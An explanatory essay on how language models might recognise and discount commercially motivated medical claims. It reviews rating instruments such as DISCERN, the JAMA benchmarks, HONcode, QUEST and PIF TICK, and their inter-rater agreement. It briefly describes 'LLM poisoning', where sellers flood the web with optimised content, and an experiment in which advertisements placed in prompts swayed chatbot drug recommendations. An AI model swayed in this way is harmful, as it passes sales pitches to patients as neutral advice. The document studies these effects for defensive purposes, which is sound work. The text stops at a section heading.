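# Teaching language models to discount medical claims from interested parties

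## What counts as medical content from an interested party

Health information is any text, image or recording about a disease, test or treatment. Doctors, public agencies and researchers write some of it. Companies that sell drugs, tests, supplements and procedures write much of the rest, or pay others to write it. People find this material in magazines, on television, through search engines and now through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce new text. DHInsights, a digital health outlet, reports that Microsoft counts 50 million consumer health questions a day to its Copilot products, and that OpenAI counts 230 million people a week who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

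A search engine gives a list of pages, while a chatbot usually gives one answer. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Advertising and large language models*, argue that the list acted as a buffer because people could compare sources before deciding which to trust. With a single answer, the chatbot has to do most of the weighing before the reader sees anything. So it matters whether a model can tell who is behind a medical claim and what they stand to gain, and how it uses that information.

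### Interest, conflict of interest and disclosure

An interested party is a person or organisation that gains, financially or otherwise, if people believe a medical claim. A medical claim is commercially motivated if someone who makes it or pays for it profits when others accept it. Such a claim may be true or false.

A drug advertisement is the clearest case. US law lets companies advertise prescription drugs to the public under certain conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in September 2025, when it announced a crackdown on misleading advertising, that advertisements must fairly balance risks and benefits, disclose financial relationships and include the major side effects. Promotion doesn't always look like an advertisement. *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists,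 describes a morning television segment in which the Olympic athlete Simone Biles, a spokesperson for the drug maker Arcutis, discussed her use of the company's drug Zoryve and its benefits without mentioning its risks.

Company-funded trials are a less obvious case. The company that hopes to sell a new drug usually pays for the trials done before a regulator approves it. These trials favour the sponsor's product more often than independent trials do, but they also provide most of the evidence about a new drug.

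A clinic's treatment page also counts. *Digital Archiving of Direct-to-Consumer Marketing Claims* (Turner, 2026) describes a worldwide market in which businesses advertise stem cell treatments (injections of cells that can develop into other kinds of cell) without convincing evidence that they are safe or work. Researchers who study these pages use the term "tokens of legitimacy" for the signs of science that the pages borrow. Some of the businesses also charge patients to take part in "studies", and Turner regards a few of these as little more than marketing devices.

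Influencers also promote medical tests on social media. *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues, 2025) examined 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five tests that companies market to healthy people, including full-body MRI scans and gut microbiome tests. In 68% of the posts, the account holder had a visible financial interest. For example, they sold the test, offered a discount code, noted a paid partnership or had received the test for free.

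Three more kinds of content count as coming from an interested party. A supplement seller's blog runs an article on the signs of magnesium deficiency, with a link to the shop at the bottom. A patient group that gets most of its budget from a drug's manufacturer campaigns for insurers to cover that drug, though its members may want this too and may be right to. In a lawsuit over a side effect, the patients' lawyers pay one expert, the manufacturer pays another, and the two reach opposite conclusions. Both experts are interested parties, though one of them may well be correct.

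A conflict of interest is narrower than an interest. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. Primary interests include patients' welfare and the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. By this definition, a supplement shop has an interest but no conflict, because selling is its job. A doctor who takes fees from the shop and advises patients about supplements has both an interest and a conflict.

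The committee insisted that a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. Having one implies nothing about a person's character, a point the University of New Mexico also makes in its guidance to staff. Influence can also work without the person noticing, and small gifts may be enough, so a speaker's sincerity is little evidence that they are unbiased. The committee focused on money because money is easier to measure and regulate than ambition. It did not consider money more corrupting. Financial interests can also be easier for a model to detect, because payments sometimes leave traces in a text, while a professor's attachment to the theory that made their name usually doesn't.

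Disclosure is a source's own statement of who paid for the content and what the source stands to gain. Conflict-of-interest policies rely heavily on it, but its obvious weakness is that the interested party has to provide it. The FDA complained in the same announcement of undisclosed paid promotion by influencers. Nickel and colleagues could count only visible interests, so the true figure is probably higher than their 68%. A missing disclosure is therefore poor evidence that no interest exists.

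### False, interested and unpopular are different things

People tend to treat three complaints about a medical claim as one: that it is false, that it comes from someone with something to sell, and that it is unpopular, meaning that few qualified people believe it, whatever the public thinks. A claim can easily have one of these problems without the others.

Hospitals charge a great deal for bone marrow transplants, a stem cell treatment, and advertise their transplant centres. They therefore have a financial interest in claiming that these transplants can cure some leukaemias, but the claim is true and practically every specialist accepts it. A private clinic that claims on its page that stem cells treat autism has just as strong an interest, and its claim lacks good evidence and has little specialist support.

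A medical claim can be popular and wrong even when no industry stands to gain much from it, as happened with advice on peanuts. In 2000, American paediatricians' official advice was to keep peanuts away from high-risk infants until the age of three, to prevent allergy. In 2015, a randomised trial known as LEAP found that feeding peanut to such infants early cut the rate of peanut allergy by about four fifths. The allergists who had doubted the official advice before the trial were disinterested and right. They held a legitimate minority view, which is a position that few qualified people hold and that rests on evidence or argument others can check. Their view would have been legitimate even if the trial had gone the other way.

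Classification is awkward when the properties overlap, as with a small company selling a new treatment that works but that most doctors reject. Only the evidence distinguishes this company from the stem cell clinic, not anything about the seller or the number of supporters.

Calling such content "false" is sometimes inaccurate. Jeremy Snyder, a health scientist who studies the stem cell market, says in Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) that the field contains legitimate science and promising research, but that much more work is needed before anyone can confirm benefits for Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. The clinics' claims are therefore unsupported, but they have not been refuted. A text can also mislead through what it emphasizes, even if every sentence in it is true. Of the posts that Nickel and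 colleagues read, 87.1% mentioned benefits of the test and 14.7% mentioned harms.

### Why discounting is not disbelief

Discounting a claim means giving it less weight as evidence because its source is an interested party. This moves belief back toward where it stood before the claim, but not past that point.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in ten chance that a supplement eases joint pain. If a rheumatologist with nothing to gain says it does, the reader might move to four in ten. If only the manufacturer says so, the reader should stay near one in ten. The manufacturer would very likely have said it whether or not the supplement worked, so the statement carries little information. But the reader should not drop to one in fifty, because the sales pitch would be evidence against the product only if makers of useless supplements advertised more than makers of useful ones. That may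 be true in some markets, but it would need evidence.

The discount applies to the seller's own assertions. If a manufacturer's page cites a trial, the trial is separate evidence with its own strengths and weaknesses, possibly including who paid for it.

An interested party's silence about harms also needs discounting, which is easier to overlook. If an independent reviewer describes a test without mentioning harms, that is some reason to think the harms are small, but a seller's silence is a much weaker reason. In the posts that Nickel and colleagues studied, the odds that a post mentioned harms were about a quarter as high when the account holder had a financial interest as when no interest was visible. The direction is unsurprising, but the comparison is unadjusted and the researchers chose tests that already worried experts, so the figure may not apply to other medical topics.

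A source's interest matters most where the content is hard to check, and should matter less as checking gets easier. One can object that a reader should simply judge the claim. The Institute of Medicine committee considered a version of this objection from professionals who wanted others to judge their decisions and ignore their finances. It replied that many of the people a decision affects cannot judge it, that those who can may manage it only after the damage has occurred, and that many medical decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on several sides. This reply is strong for a patient reading a clinic's page at home, but weaker for a reader who can find and appraise the trials, as a language model may sometimes be able to do.

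### How the content reaches a language model

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, until it predicts text well across a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to shape how the model behaves. Retrieval searches the web or a database when a question is asked and gives the model passages from the results. In prompting, the user or the operator (the business that has built a product on the model) directly gives the model text to work from.

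Marketing copy can reach a model by any of these routes. Training data mixes sellers' pages with everything else, and a model may absorb a claim without keeping any usable link to the page it came from. Crossman and colleagues warn of "LLM poisoning", in which a person or company with enough resources could flood the internet with search-optimised articles, reviews and AI-generated text, making one seller's opinion look like widespread endorsement. They describe a possibility and did not measure how often it happens. Training data may also contain too little criticism of sellers, because some of it is never published. Turner recounts how the International Society for Stem Cell Research planned to publish clinics' answers to questions about their oversight, but gave up the plan after hearing from lawyers representing the businesses.

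Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots common questions about stem cells and three conditions, in 540 queries across five cities, and classified the 5,025 links the chatbots retrieved. For-profit businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, research institutions for 49.1%, and government and other public bodies for 3.7%. For-profit sellers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok, so how often a chatbot links to sellers depends a lot on how the company built it. Stem cell medicine is unusually commercial, and sellers' overall share is probably lower for questions about topics such as measles.

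In that study, 17.3% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions had mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics had published pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches.

The type of website doesn't reliably show whether a medical claim comes from an interested party. eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* covers a study of German-language health searches, which found that Google's AI summaries cited YouTube more than any other source. Academic journals and government health institutions together made up about 1% of citations. Google responded that health authorities and licensed professionals also publish on YouTube. They do, so a model has to consider who made a video, not just its web address.

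Medical content from an interested party reaches a model most directly through the prompt. A user may paste in a clinic's brochure and ask for a summary. An operator may be the seller, such as a supplement shop that instructs its chatbot to recommend the shop's products. The prompt can also contain advertising. In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, Shryock (2026) reports an experiment in which placing a labelled advertisement before a clinical case raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Often, all the options were clinically appropriate.

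### Two errors, and how to count them

A model can err by repeating a seller's claim as neutral fact. Snyder complained that the chatbots did this, presenting information as "a sort of ground truth" with a small link to a source that looked reputable. A model can also err by suppressing a sound claim because of who makes it or how few people hold it. Dismissing everything about stem cells would protect some patients from the clinics, but it would also hide approved therapies and properly run trials, which Turner distinguishes from what the clinics sell.

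An evaluation has to count both errors, because a model can eliminate one by committing more of the other. A model that trusts everyone never wrongly suppresses a claim, and one that dismisses every seller and dissenter never passes on a sales pitch.

Researchers who test detectors use three standard quantities for this. Take a detector that flags pages from interested parties:

- Sensitivity is the share of interested pages that the detector flags.
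- The false positive rate is the share of other pages that it flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of flagged pages that really do come from interested parties.

A detector's precision depends on how common interested pages are. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the proportion of interested pages, then precision equals *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% checks 1,000 links with the mix that Snyder and colleagues found for Llama. It correctly flags 477 of the 530 sellers' links and wrongly flags 47 of the other 470, so its precision is 91%. On 1,000 links with Claude's mix, the same detector correctly flags 36 of 40 and wrongly flags 96 of 960, so its precision falls to 27%. Nearly three out of four flags then land on a source with nothing to sell, and a model that discounted every flagged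 page would mostly discount the wrong ones.

A detector can have a low false positive rate and still flag every legitimate minority view. For example, if 20 of 1,000 disinterested pages put forward legitimate minority views, a detector that flags those 20 and 10 others has a false positive rate of only 3%. If the model then omits whatever the detector flags, its false suppression rate, the share of legitimate minority views that it wrongly flags, omits or dismisses, is 100%. To measure this, testers have to collect legitimate minority views and count them separately.

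The detector looks for medical content from interested parties, so a flag on an accurate drug advertisement is correct. The model would make a mistake if it then took the flag to mean that the advertisement was false.

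## How the criteria for judging health information were built

In the second half of the 1990s, as medical advice spread across the web, several groups wrote quality criteria, fixed sets of questions for rating health information. The best known are DISCERN, the JAMA benchmarks and the HONcode. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* lists DISCERN and the JAMA benchmarks, along with the newer QUEST, among the instruments still most widely used to rate online health information. Researchers also apply the older instruments to chatbots. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, for example, uses them to score answers about a hormone disorder. Anyone teaching a language model to recognize trustworthy medical text will probably start from these lists, so it matters how the criteria apply to information from sellers.

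### DISCERN

DISCERN is a questionnaire for judging written information about treatment choices. A team led by Sasha Shepperd and Deborah Charnock at the University of Oxford developed it with money from the British Library and the National Health Service (NHS). From the start, the project aimed to set quality thresholds for leaflets from the pharmaceutical industry as well as those from NHS bodies, charities and self-help groups.

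The team began by recruiting an expert panel. *The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) lists 15 members, none of whom represented a drug company. They included three hospital specialists, two general practitioners, three people from self-help groups, a health journalist, a medical publisher and a representative of the Plain English Campaign.

The panel then analysed a random sample of patient information on heart attack, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome, and based its criteria on what it found. The team chose these conditions because the evidence behind their treatments differed in strength. In the 1990s, doctors had large trials of treatments for heart attack but far less evidence on treating chronic fatigue syndrome. The choice was sensible because criteria drawn only from heart attack leaflets might have required a kind of proof that no honest leaflet on chronic fatigue syndrome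 could have supplied.

Next, the panel tried a draft questionnaire on a new random sample of material about the same three conditions. The team measured agreement among the panel members with weighted kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. The panel discussed the results and redrafted the questions. Then 15 people who provided health information for a living and 13 members of self-help groups used the new version to rate leaflets from 19 national self-help organisations. The journal article *DISCERN* (1999) reports moderate agreement on overall quality within the panel and less among the self-help group members.

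The 28 people in this last trial also answered eight questions about DISCERN, and they thought it covered the right things. Their opinion is useful, but it doesn't establish whether high-scoring leaflets are accurate. Every leaflet in the trial came from a self-help organisation, so the trial didn't test how DISCERN performs on a leaflet written by a seller.

The finished instrument has 15 questions, each scored from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). Questions 1 to 8 concern the reliability of the publication: its aims, whether it achieves them, its relevance, its sources, its dates, its balance, its pointers to further help and its treatment of uncertainty. Questions 9 to 15 cover how each treatment works, its benefits, its risks, what happens without treatment, the effect on quality of life, the existence of other options and support for making the decision with others. A sixteenth item asks for an overall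 rating from 1 to 5, which is the rater's own judgement and not an average, though Charnock tells raters to call a publication good only if it did well on most of the questions.

The items on sources, balance and uncertainty in the University of Oxford's *DISCERN* questionnaire are the most useful against a sales pitch. Question 4 is whether it is clear "what sources of information were used", not counting the author and producer. Question 6 is "Is it balanced and unbiased?" In its hints for that question, *DISCERN* tells raters to look for a range of sources and an outside review, and to be wary of a text that covers only one treatment, relies on single cases or uses alarmist language. Question 8 is whether the text refers to "areas of uncertainty", with a warning about treatments said to work for everyone.

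None of the questions covers who paid for the publication. According to the handbook, raters should answer question 6 without regard to "what you know about the author or producer", because respected doctors and charities can produce poor information and unknown authors can produce good information. This rule protects obscure writers with sound arguments, and therefore some legitimate minority views. But it also forbids discounting, so a rater who knows that a manufacturer wrote the leaflet has to score it as if a university had.

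A commercial interest can still lower a text's balance score indirectly. The handbook's example of a text that deserves a 1 is an invented leaflet about a skin treatment, written by a doctor and distributed by a self-help organisation. Its only sources are the scientist who developed and sells the treatment and one patient with a miraculous cure. The leaflet fails for several reasons, including its thin sources and its frightening language about every alternative. A more careful seller could avoid all these faults by citing several studies, mentioning other treatments and writing calmly.

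Some of the other questions are easy for a seller to satisfy. Question 10 requires only that the text mention a benefit of each treatment, whatever its size, and the handbook's examples of top-scoring sentences include a promise of "a complete cure within a few weeks" for most people. Question 11 likewise requires only that the text mention a risk. Charnock explains that DISCERN cannot establish whether a publication is accurate, because that would mean checking it against other sources, and the team wanted a reader without specialist knowledge to be able to use it alone.

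Researchers who rate videos often use a shortened version of DISCERN. *The quality and reliability of short videos about Marfan syndrome* uses one with five yes-or-no items, on aims, sources, balance, further information and uncertainty. This version drops the question about risks, although Charnock had told users not to separate the questions. The omission matters when judging promotional content, because posts like those Nickel and colleagues studied often leave out harms.

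### The JAMA benchmarks

The JAMA benchmarks are much shorter and come from an editorial, not from a development study. Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio (1997), in *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet*, proposed four things that a medical website should provide:

- **Authorship:** the names of authors and contributors, with their affiliations and credentials.
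- **Attribution:** references and sources for the content, and copyright information.
- **Disclosure:** a prominent and full statement of who owns the site, any sponsorship, advertising or commercial funding, and potential conflicts of interest.
- **Currency:** the dates when the content was posted and updated.

Researchers usually give one point for each benchmark, for a total of 0 to 4. The editorial's subtitle, "Let the reader and viewer beware", fits the benchmarks because they give readers reasons for caution and leave readers to act on them.

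The total can mislead when it is read as a measure of trustworthiness. The supplement seller's article on the signs of magnesium deficiency would score 4 out of 4 if the shop's nutritionist signed and dated it, and if it cited two trials and disclosed that the shop owns the site and profits from sales. A retired doctor's undated personal page with the same advice, no references and no statement about funding might score 1, though the doctor has nothing to sell. The chatbot comparison above avoids this mistake by treating the JAMA score only as an indicator of traceability and source transparency.

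### The HONcode and its certificate

The Health On the Net Foundation (HON), based in Geneva, went further and checked websites itself. It began work on its code of conduct, the HONcode, in 1996, adapting conventions that medical journal editors had written for print. Health On the Net's *The HON Code of Conduct for medical and health Web sites* sets out eight principles:

1. **Authority:** medically qualified people give the advice, unless the site clearly states otherwise.
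2. **Complementarity:** the information supports the relationship between patient and doctor and does not replace it.
3. **Privacy:** the site keeps visitors' data confidential.
4. **Attribution:** the site cites its sources and dates its medical pages.
5. **Justifiability:** the site backs claims about a treatment, product or service with "appropriate, balanced evidence".
6. **Transparency:** the site presents information clearly and gives a contact address.
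7. **Financial disclosure:** the site names the organisations that support it with money, services or material.
8. **Advertising policy:** the site states whether advertising funds it, and visitors can tell the advertising from the site's own content.

Three of the HONcode's principles (5, 7 and 8) deal with commerce, more than in either of the other two instruments. Health On the Net (HON) later tightened them. Its *HONcode Guidelines* required health professionals who wrote for a site to declare their links with makers of health products and cosmetics. A professional who recommended a single brand had to explain that they regularly prescribed it and mention that other products existed.

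In the early years, a site could display the HON logo by agreeing to follow the principles. *Evidence-based Patient Choice and Consumer health informatics in the Internet age* objected in 2001 that HON had no way to enforce them, so nobody knew how many of the several thousand sites with the logo complied. It also noted that visitors cannot verify whether a site is honest about its funding. Stricter policing could solve the first problem, but it would do little about concealed funding.

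HON introduced stricter policing. Ball (2016) describes the mature system in *Twenty Years of Health On the Net*. Sites applied voluntarily. A medical team checked each site by hand against HON's principles and sent its editors a report on what to change. A site that passed could display a dated seal, and HON then monitored the site through complaints, automatic surveillance and further manual checks. About 20% of applicants failed the initial inspection.

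Ball also cites a comparison in which 89% of certified sites met all eight principles, against 0.6% of randomly chosen health sites that had not applied for certification. The comparison is nearly circular, because HON certified sites for meeting those principles. It shows that the seal meant something about a site's procedures, but not that the medical content was better. Ball, a co-founder of HON, says the foundation did not directly evaluate the content.

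*Accessing Reliable Health Information on the Web*, by Boyer, Gaudinat and colleagues, reports that a manual evaluation took 80 minutes on average. HON had evaluated more than 20,000 sites by 2016, which at that average would have taken over 26,000 hours. The foundation also built software to detect the principles automatically, partly to reduce this work.

Certification was originally free because public funds paid for it. In 2014 HON introduced an annual fee for recertification, from 50 euros for non-profit sites to 325 euros for prominent commercial ones. Ball reports that by 2016 HON had asked half of the previously certified sites to pay, and that 32% had done so. The fees were small, but they gave HON a financial interest in keeping the sites it was supposed to judge. Nothing suggests that this conflict of interest changed HON's decisions.

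*Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'* (Cherian, 2023) passed on a notice from HON's website, which said that the foundation would permanently close the service on 15 December 2022 and gave no reason except that it could no longer maintain it. The moderator of the forum where Cherian posted the notice, a long-standing supporter of the HONcode, thought that only a tiny minority of health website users had ever known about the code. An earlier HON project also suggests that the public took little notice of the certification. Between 2006 and 2009, HON labelled certified pages in a test version of a Google search service, then dropped the project after finding that people didn't use it.

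### Instruments that ask about conflicts of interest

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) deal with commercial interest more directly than the instruments of the 1990s. They apply to decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that take patients through their options. In 2005, 122 researchers, practitioners, patients and policy makers from 14 countries agreed on the standards by voting in rounds. The resulting checklist has two items on conflicts of interest. A decision aid has to report who funded it, and whether its authors or their organisations stand to gain or lose by what patients choose. The second item is more precise than a list of sponsors because it covers how the money is connected to the patient's decision.

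A committee later reviewed these items in *Disclosing conflicts of interest in patient decision aids* (Barry, Chan and colleagues, 2013). It screened 874 titles for evidence that disclosure in decision aids reduces biased decisions and found no study that had tested this. The committee still recommended keeping the items, based on indirect evidence from research publishing and clinical care. It asked for the disclosures to appear "prominently and in plain language", next to the medical information and not in fine print. It argued that patients may not know that a funder makes one of the products under discussion.

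The committee members also doubted that disclosure is enough. They proposed a further criterion, which a decision aid would meet only by including a statement that it had received no money from companies selling any of the tests or treatments it describes. Unlike the older criteria, which reward disclosing an interest, this one rewards not having one. An accurate and balanced decision aid from a manufacturer would therefore fail. That seems acceptable for decision aids, which are meant to be neutral between options and which someone else can usually write. The same rule would be much harder to accept for trials of new drugs, because it would exclude most of them.

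QUEST, the Quality Evaluation Scoring Tool, also has an item called "conflict of interest", but it measures something different. In *The QUEST for quality online health information*, Robillard, Jun and colleagues (2018) wanted a short tool that gives a numerical score and applies to any health topic. They took their criteria from three earlier sets, including the JAMA benchmarks, and weighted each criterion by how much it mattered to the quality of a sample of websites and by its ethical implications. They compared QUEST with DISCERN, the HONcode and one other tool, and credited only QUEST with covering conflicts of interest.

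*Assessing COVID-19 Health Information on Google Using the Quality Evaluation Scoring Tool* (Bachu, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) gives the full scoring rules for QUEST's conflict of interest item. An article scores 0 if it endorses or promotes something to prevent or treat the condition, such as a supplement, 1 if it promotes an educational product or service, such as a book, and 2 if the rater finds it unbiased. The rater multiplies this score by three, so the item contributes up to 6 of QUEST's 28 points. The score doesn't depend on funding or disclosure. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* describes QUEST as evaluating "conflict of interest disclosure", an easy mistake to make from the item's name.

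This rule can produce scores that are too high or too low. A company can get all 6 points for an article that frightens readers about magnesium deficiency but names no product. A link to the company's shop at the bottom may not count against it, because Robillard and colleagues told raters to ignore links and advertising outside the main text. A disinterested doctor who recommends an effective drug could get 0 if the rater takes the rule literally. Raters have some room for judgement, though. In *The Quality, Readability, and Accuracy of the Information on Google About Cannabis*, raters gave 1 to pages that promoted the sale of cannabis or directed readers to a place to buy it. So the item tests for sales language, which is only one sign of an interested party.

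### The PIF TICK

Britain now has a scheme that resembles HON's. The Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who produce health information, launched the PIF TICK quality mark in May 2020. Five years later, the Forum's *PIF TICK celebrates its 5th anniversary* reported more than 150 certified organisations. Like HON, the Forum certifies the producer and its methods, not each page. According to the Forum's *How to Apply for the PIF TICK Trust Mark for Health Information*, charities, NHS trusts, private companies and individuals can all apply. They pay a fee that covers the scheme's costs, and an independent assessor reviews them every year against ten criteria.

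Patient Information Forum's *PIF TICK Criteria at a glance* (2024) requires producers to identify conflicts of interest and record both the conflicts and what they did about them. Producers must also explain risks and benefits in a balanced way, comply with the rules on promoting medicines and document any use of AI. Requiring a record of the action taken improves on the HONcode, because it treats a conflict as something to manage as well as disclose. However, the criteria don't require producers to publish that record, so a reader, or a chatbot retrieving the page, may see the PIF TICK mark without learning what the conflict was.

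In Patient Information Forum's *Open letter*, 115 British health charities and membership organisations ask the government for a framework to verify trusted sources, building on schemes such as the PIF TICK, and ask that AI systems prioritise verified sources. If that happened, certification would partly determine which medical claims people read. The Forum belongs to the coalition behind the letter and charges for the PIF TICK, so it would gain from the change. The proposal may still be good, but the Forum's support deserves the same discount as any other interested party's.

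### What earns the points

The table shows the items in each instrument that bear most directly on commercial interest.

| Instrument | Item | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | Question 6 | Balance: several sources, other options, calm language |
| DISCERN | Questions 8 and 11 | Mentioning uncertainty, and a risk of each treatment |
| JAMA benchmarks | Disclosure | Disclosing ownership, funding and conflicts |
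| HONcode | Principle 5 | Balanced evidence for claims about products |
| HONcode | Principle 7 | Disclosing funders |
| HONcode | Principle 8 | Separating advertising from content |
| IPDAS, 2005 | Two items on conflicts | Disclosing the funder and who stands to gain |
| IPDAS, 2013 proposal | Added item | Absence of funding from sellers |
| QUEST | Conflict of interest | Absence of promotion in the text |
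| PIF TICK | Conflicts of interest | Recording conflicts and acting on them |
| PIF TICK | Risks and benefits | Balance |

The items about money mostly reward disclosure, probably because a rater can easily check for a funding statement. To judge whether the money shaped the claim, the rater would need to know what the evidence supports and compare the text with it, which is the specialist work that DISCERN's designers wanted to spare its users. The balance items and the PIF TICK's requirement for action on conflicts come closest to assessing this influence. They can catch some effects of a commercial interest, such as a missing risk or alternative, but the rater doesn't have to connect the omission with who paid.

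The JAMA benchmarks and the HONcode rate a page higher if it includes a funding statement, even though that statement gives readers the information they need to discount the page's claims. A language model trained to trust pages in proportion to these ratings would give more weight to a seller's claims because the seller had disclosed its financial interest.

### What readers look for

The public gives most of these ethical criteria little weight. Al-Jefri, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *What Is Health Information Quality?*, surveyed 329 people about what made them trust or prefer a health website, and analysed the answers of the 319 who looked for health information online. Respondents rated their agreement with 27 statements from 1 to 5. Explaining the symptoms of a disease scored highest, averaging 4.37. Disclosing the owner, sponsor or source of funds scored 3.52, well below correct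 spelling at 4.05, and a clear advertising policy came second to last at 3.13.

The researchers concluded that the public doesn't rate ethical criteria highly, but two of their results complicate this. The statement about trusting a page more if it is "free from bias or financial interest" scored 4.06, ninth of the 27, and distrust of sites that ask for payment information ranked fifth, at 4.15. These respondents seemed to care about commercial motives but to be less interested in formal documentation. The ninth-place statement is broad, though, since it combines bias with money and few people would disagree with it. The sample was also unusual, because the team recruited through social media and the University of Brighton, and about half of the respondents had a postgraduate degree or were studying for one.

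Surveys also record what people say they do, which may not match what they actually do. Al-Jefri and colleagues cite a study in which Eysenbach and Köhler watched people search for health information. None of the participants tried to find out who was behind a site, despite what people had said in focus groups. A site can therefore fully meet a disclosure criterion with a page that hardly any of its visitors open.

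## How well raters agree, and whether high scores mean accurate content

People usually score a health page with DISCERN or the HONcode to find out whether they can believe it. The scores are useful for this only if they are reliable, meaning that different raters give the same page similar scores, and valid, meaning that pages with high scores tend to be accurate. Reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Raters who counted the words on a page would agree almost perfectly, but their counts wouldn't show whether its medical claims were true. Both properties matter when training a language model on such scores, because the model would learn the raters' inconsistencies along with whatever the scores measure.

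### Agreement beyond chance

Raters sometimes agree by luck, so the percentage of times they agree overstates how reliable they are. Suppose two raters sort 100 leaflets into high and low quality. Both say "high" for 40 and both say "low" for 30. They disagree on the other 30, and each rater says "high" for 15 of those. They agree on 70 leaflets, so their observed agreement is 0.70.

Each rater has said "high" for 55 leaflets and "low" for 45. If they had dealt out those labels at random, both would have said "high" for 0.55 × 0.55 of the leaflets and "low" for 0.45 × 0.45, which adds up to 0.505. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters covered:

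kappa = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

Researchers often call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. These labels are a convention, and whether moderate agreement is good enough depends on what the scores are for.

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. Suppose both raters say "high" for 65 leaflets and "low" for 5, and disagree on the other 30, again split evenly. They still agree on 70, but each now says "high" for 80, so chance agreement rises to 0.68 and kappa drops to 0.06. Kappa is this low because the raters rarely agree on which leaflets are low quality. At least one rater called 35 leaflets low, but both did so for only five. When a kind of content is rare, as legitimate minority views are, raters can reach a high percentage of agreement and still be unable to recognise it.

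Weighted kappa suits DISCERN's five-point scale because it gives partial credit when ratings are close but not identical. Researchers use different weighting schemes, and ratings one point apart earn 75% of full credit under one common scheme but about 94% under another. The same ratings can therefore produce different kappas, so small differences between studies may not mean much.

### How far DISCERN's raters agree

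For the instrument's overall rating, *DISCERN* reports a weighted kappa of 0.53 among the expert panel (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.59), 0.40 among the information providers (0.36 to 0.43) and 0.23 among the self-help group members (0.19 to 0.27). The intervals don't overlap, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. In the two-category example above, these kappas would mean agreement on about 77, 70 and 62 leaflets out of 100, compared with about 50 for random labels.

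The comparison isn't quite fair to the self-help groups, because the panel members had written the criteria themselves and rated different leaflets with an earlier draft. Still, 0.23 is a poor result for an instrument designed for patients to use alone. Charnock wrote in the handbook that the criteria could be "consistently understood and applied by a wide range of users". The trial partly supports that claim for professionals but barely supports it for patients.

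Agreement also varied from question to question, and the developers attributed this to the subjectivity that some questions require. The handbook's instructions suggest that these include the questions on relevance and uncertainty, where Charnock warns that the rater's own judgement will be very important. For the questions on benefits and risks, a rater only has to check whether the text mentions one for each treatment, so two careful readers should nearly always agree.

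The balance question probably causes at least as much trouble. Raters score it on their "impression" of the whole text, with hints to help them develop a "feel" for bias. The handbook illustrates both high and low scores for some other questions, including those on aims, relevance and uncertainty, but for balance it illustrates only the lowest, with the invented leaflet about a miraculous skin treatment. Almost anyone would give that leaflet a 1, but a rater with a smooth company brochure has no example to help them choose between a 2, a 3 and a 4. This is an inference from the instructions, not a measured kappa, but it is worrying because balance is the question that deals most directly with a sales pitch.

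Later researchers have mostly found somewhat better agreement. When Rees, Ford and Sheard (2002) tested DISCERN on 31 leaflets about prostate cancer treatment, two raters reached a kappa of 0.65 for the overall rating, with a wide confidence interval (0.49 to 0.82) because there were so few leaflets. *Translating and Adapting the DISCERN Instrument Into a Simplified Chinese Version* reports a kappa of 0.53 and compares it with results from other countries: 0.53 for a Japanese version, 0.85 for a Brazilian one and 0.59 in a study of information for German eczema patients. The confidence interval given for the Japanese figure, 0.13 to 0.18, can't be right because it doesn't contain 0.53.

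The developers of the Chinese version also noticed that raters with stronger medical qualifications seemed to agree less with each other, whereas in the original trial agreement rose with professional knowledge of health information and experience using DISCERN. Both findings may be right, since practice with the instrument could bring raters closer together while medical knowledge gives them more to disagree about. But the developers' comparison draws on a handful of studies with different materials and languages, so the pattern they noticed may be a coincidence.

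Adding up the 15 questions seems to give more consistent results than using the overall rating. In *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*, Griffiths and Christensen (2005) had two health professionals and three people with a history of depression score 24 depression websites. All five had the DISCERN handbook but no experience with the tool. The professionals' totals correlated at 0.86, and the three pairs of consumers correlated at 0.78, 0.77 and 0.68. But correlation is more forgiving than kappa, because if one rater always scores ten points higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

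Researchers have also shortened DISCERN to save raters' time. *Brief DISCERN, six questions for the evaluation of evidence-based content* (2009) describes a version with six questions, selected using earlier ratings of 388 mental health websites to best identify good content. The researchers chose and tested the questions on data from the same six studies, so the short version might do less well on new sites, especially those on other topics.

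Raters can agree more closely on the HONcode because most of its principles concern things a site either has or lacks, such as a privacy policy. In *Are health websites credible enough for elderly self-education*, Valizadeh-Haghi, Rahmatizadeh and colleagues (2021) report a kappa of 0.733 between two supervisors who judged whether 30 websites met the code.

### Rating schemes that nobody had tested

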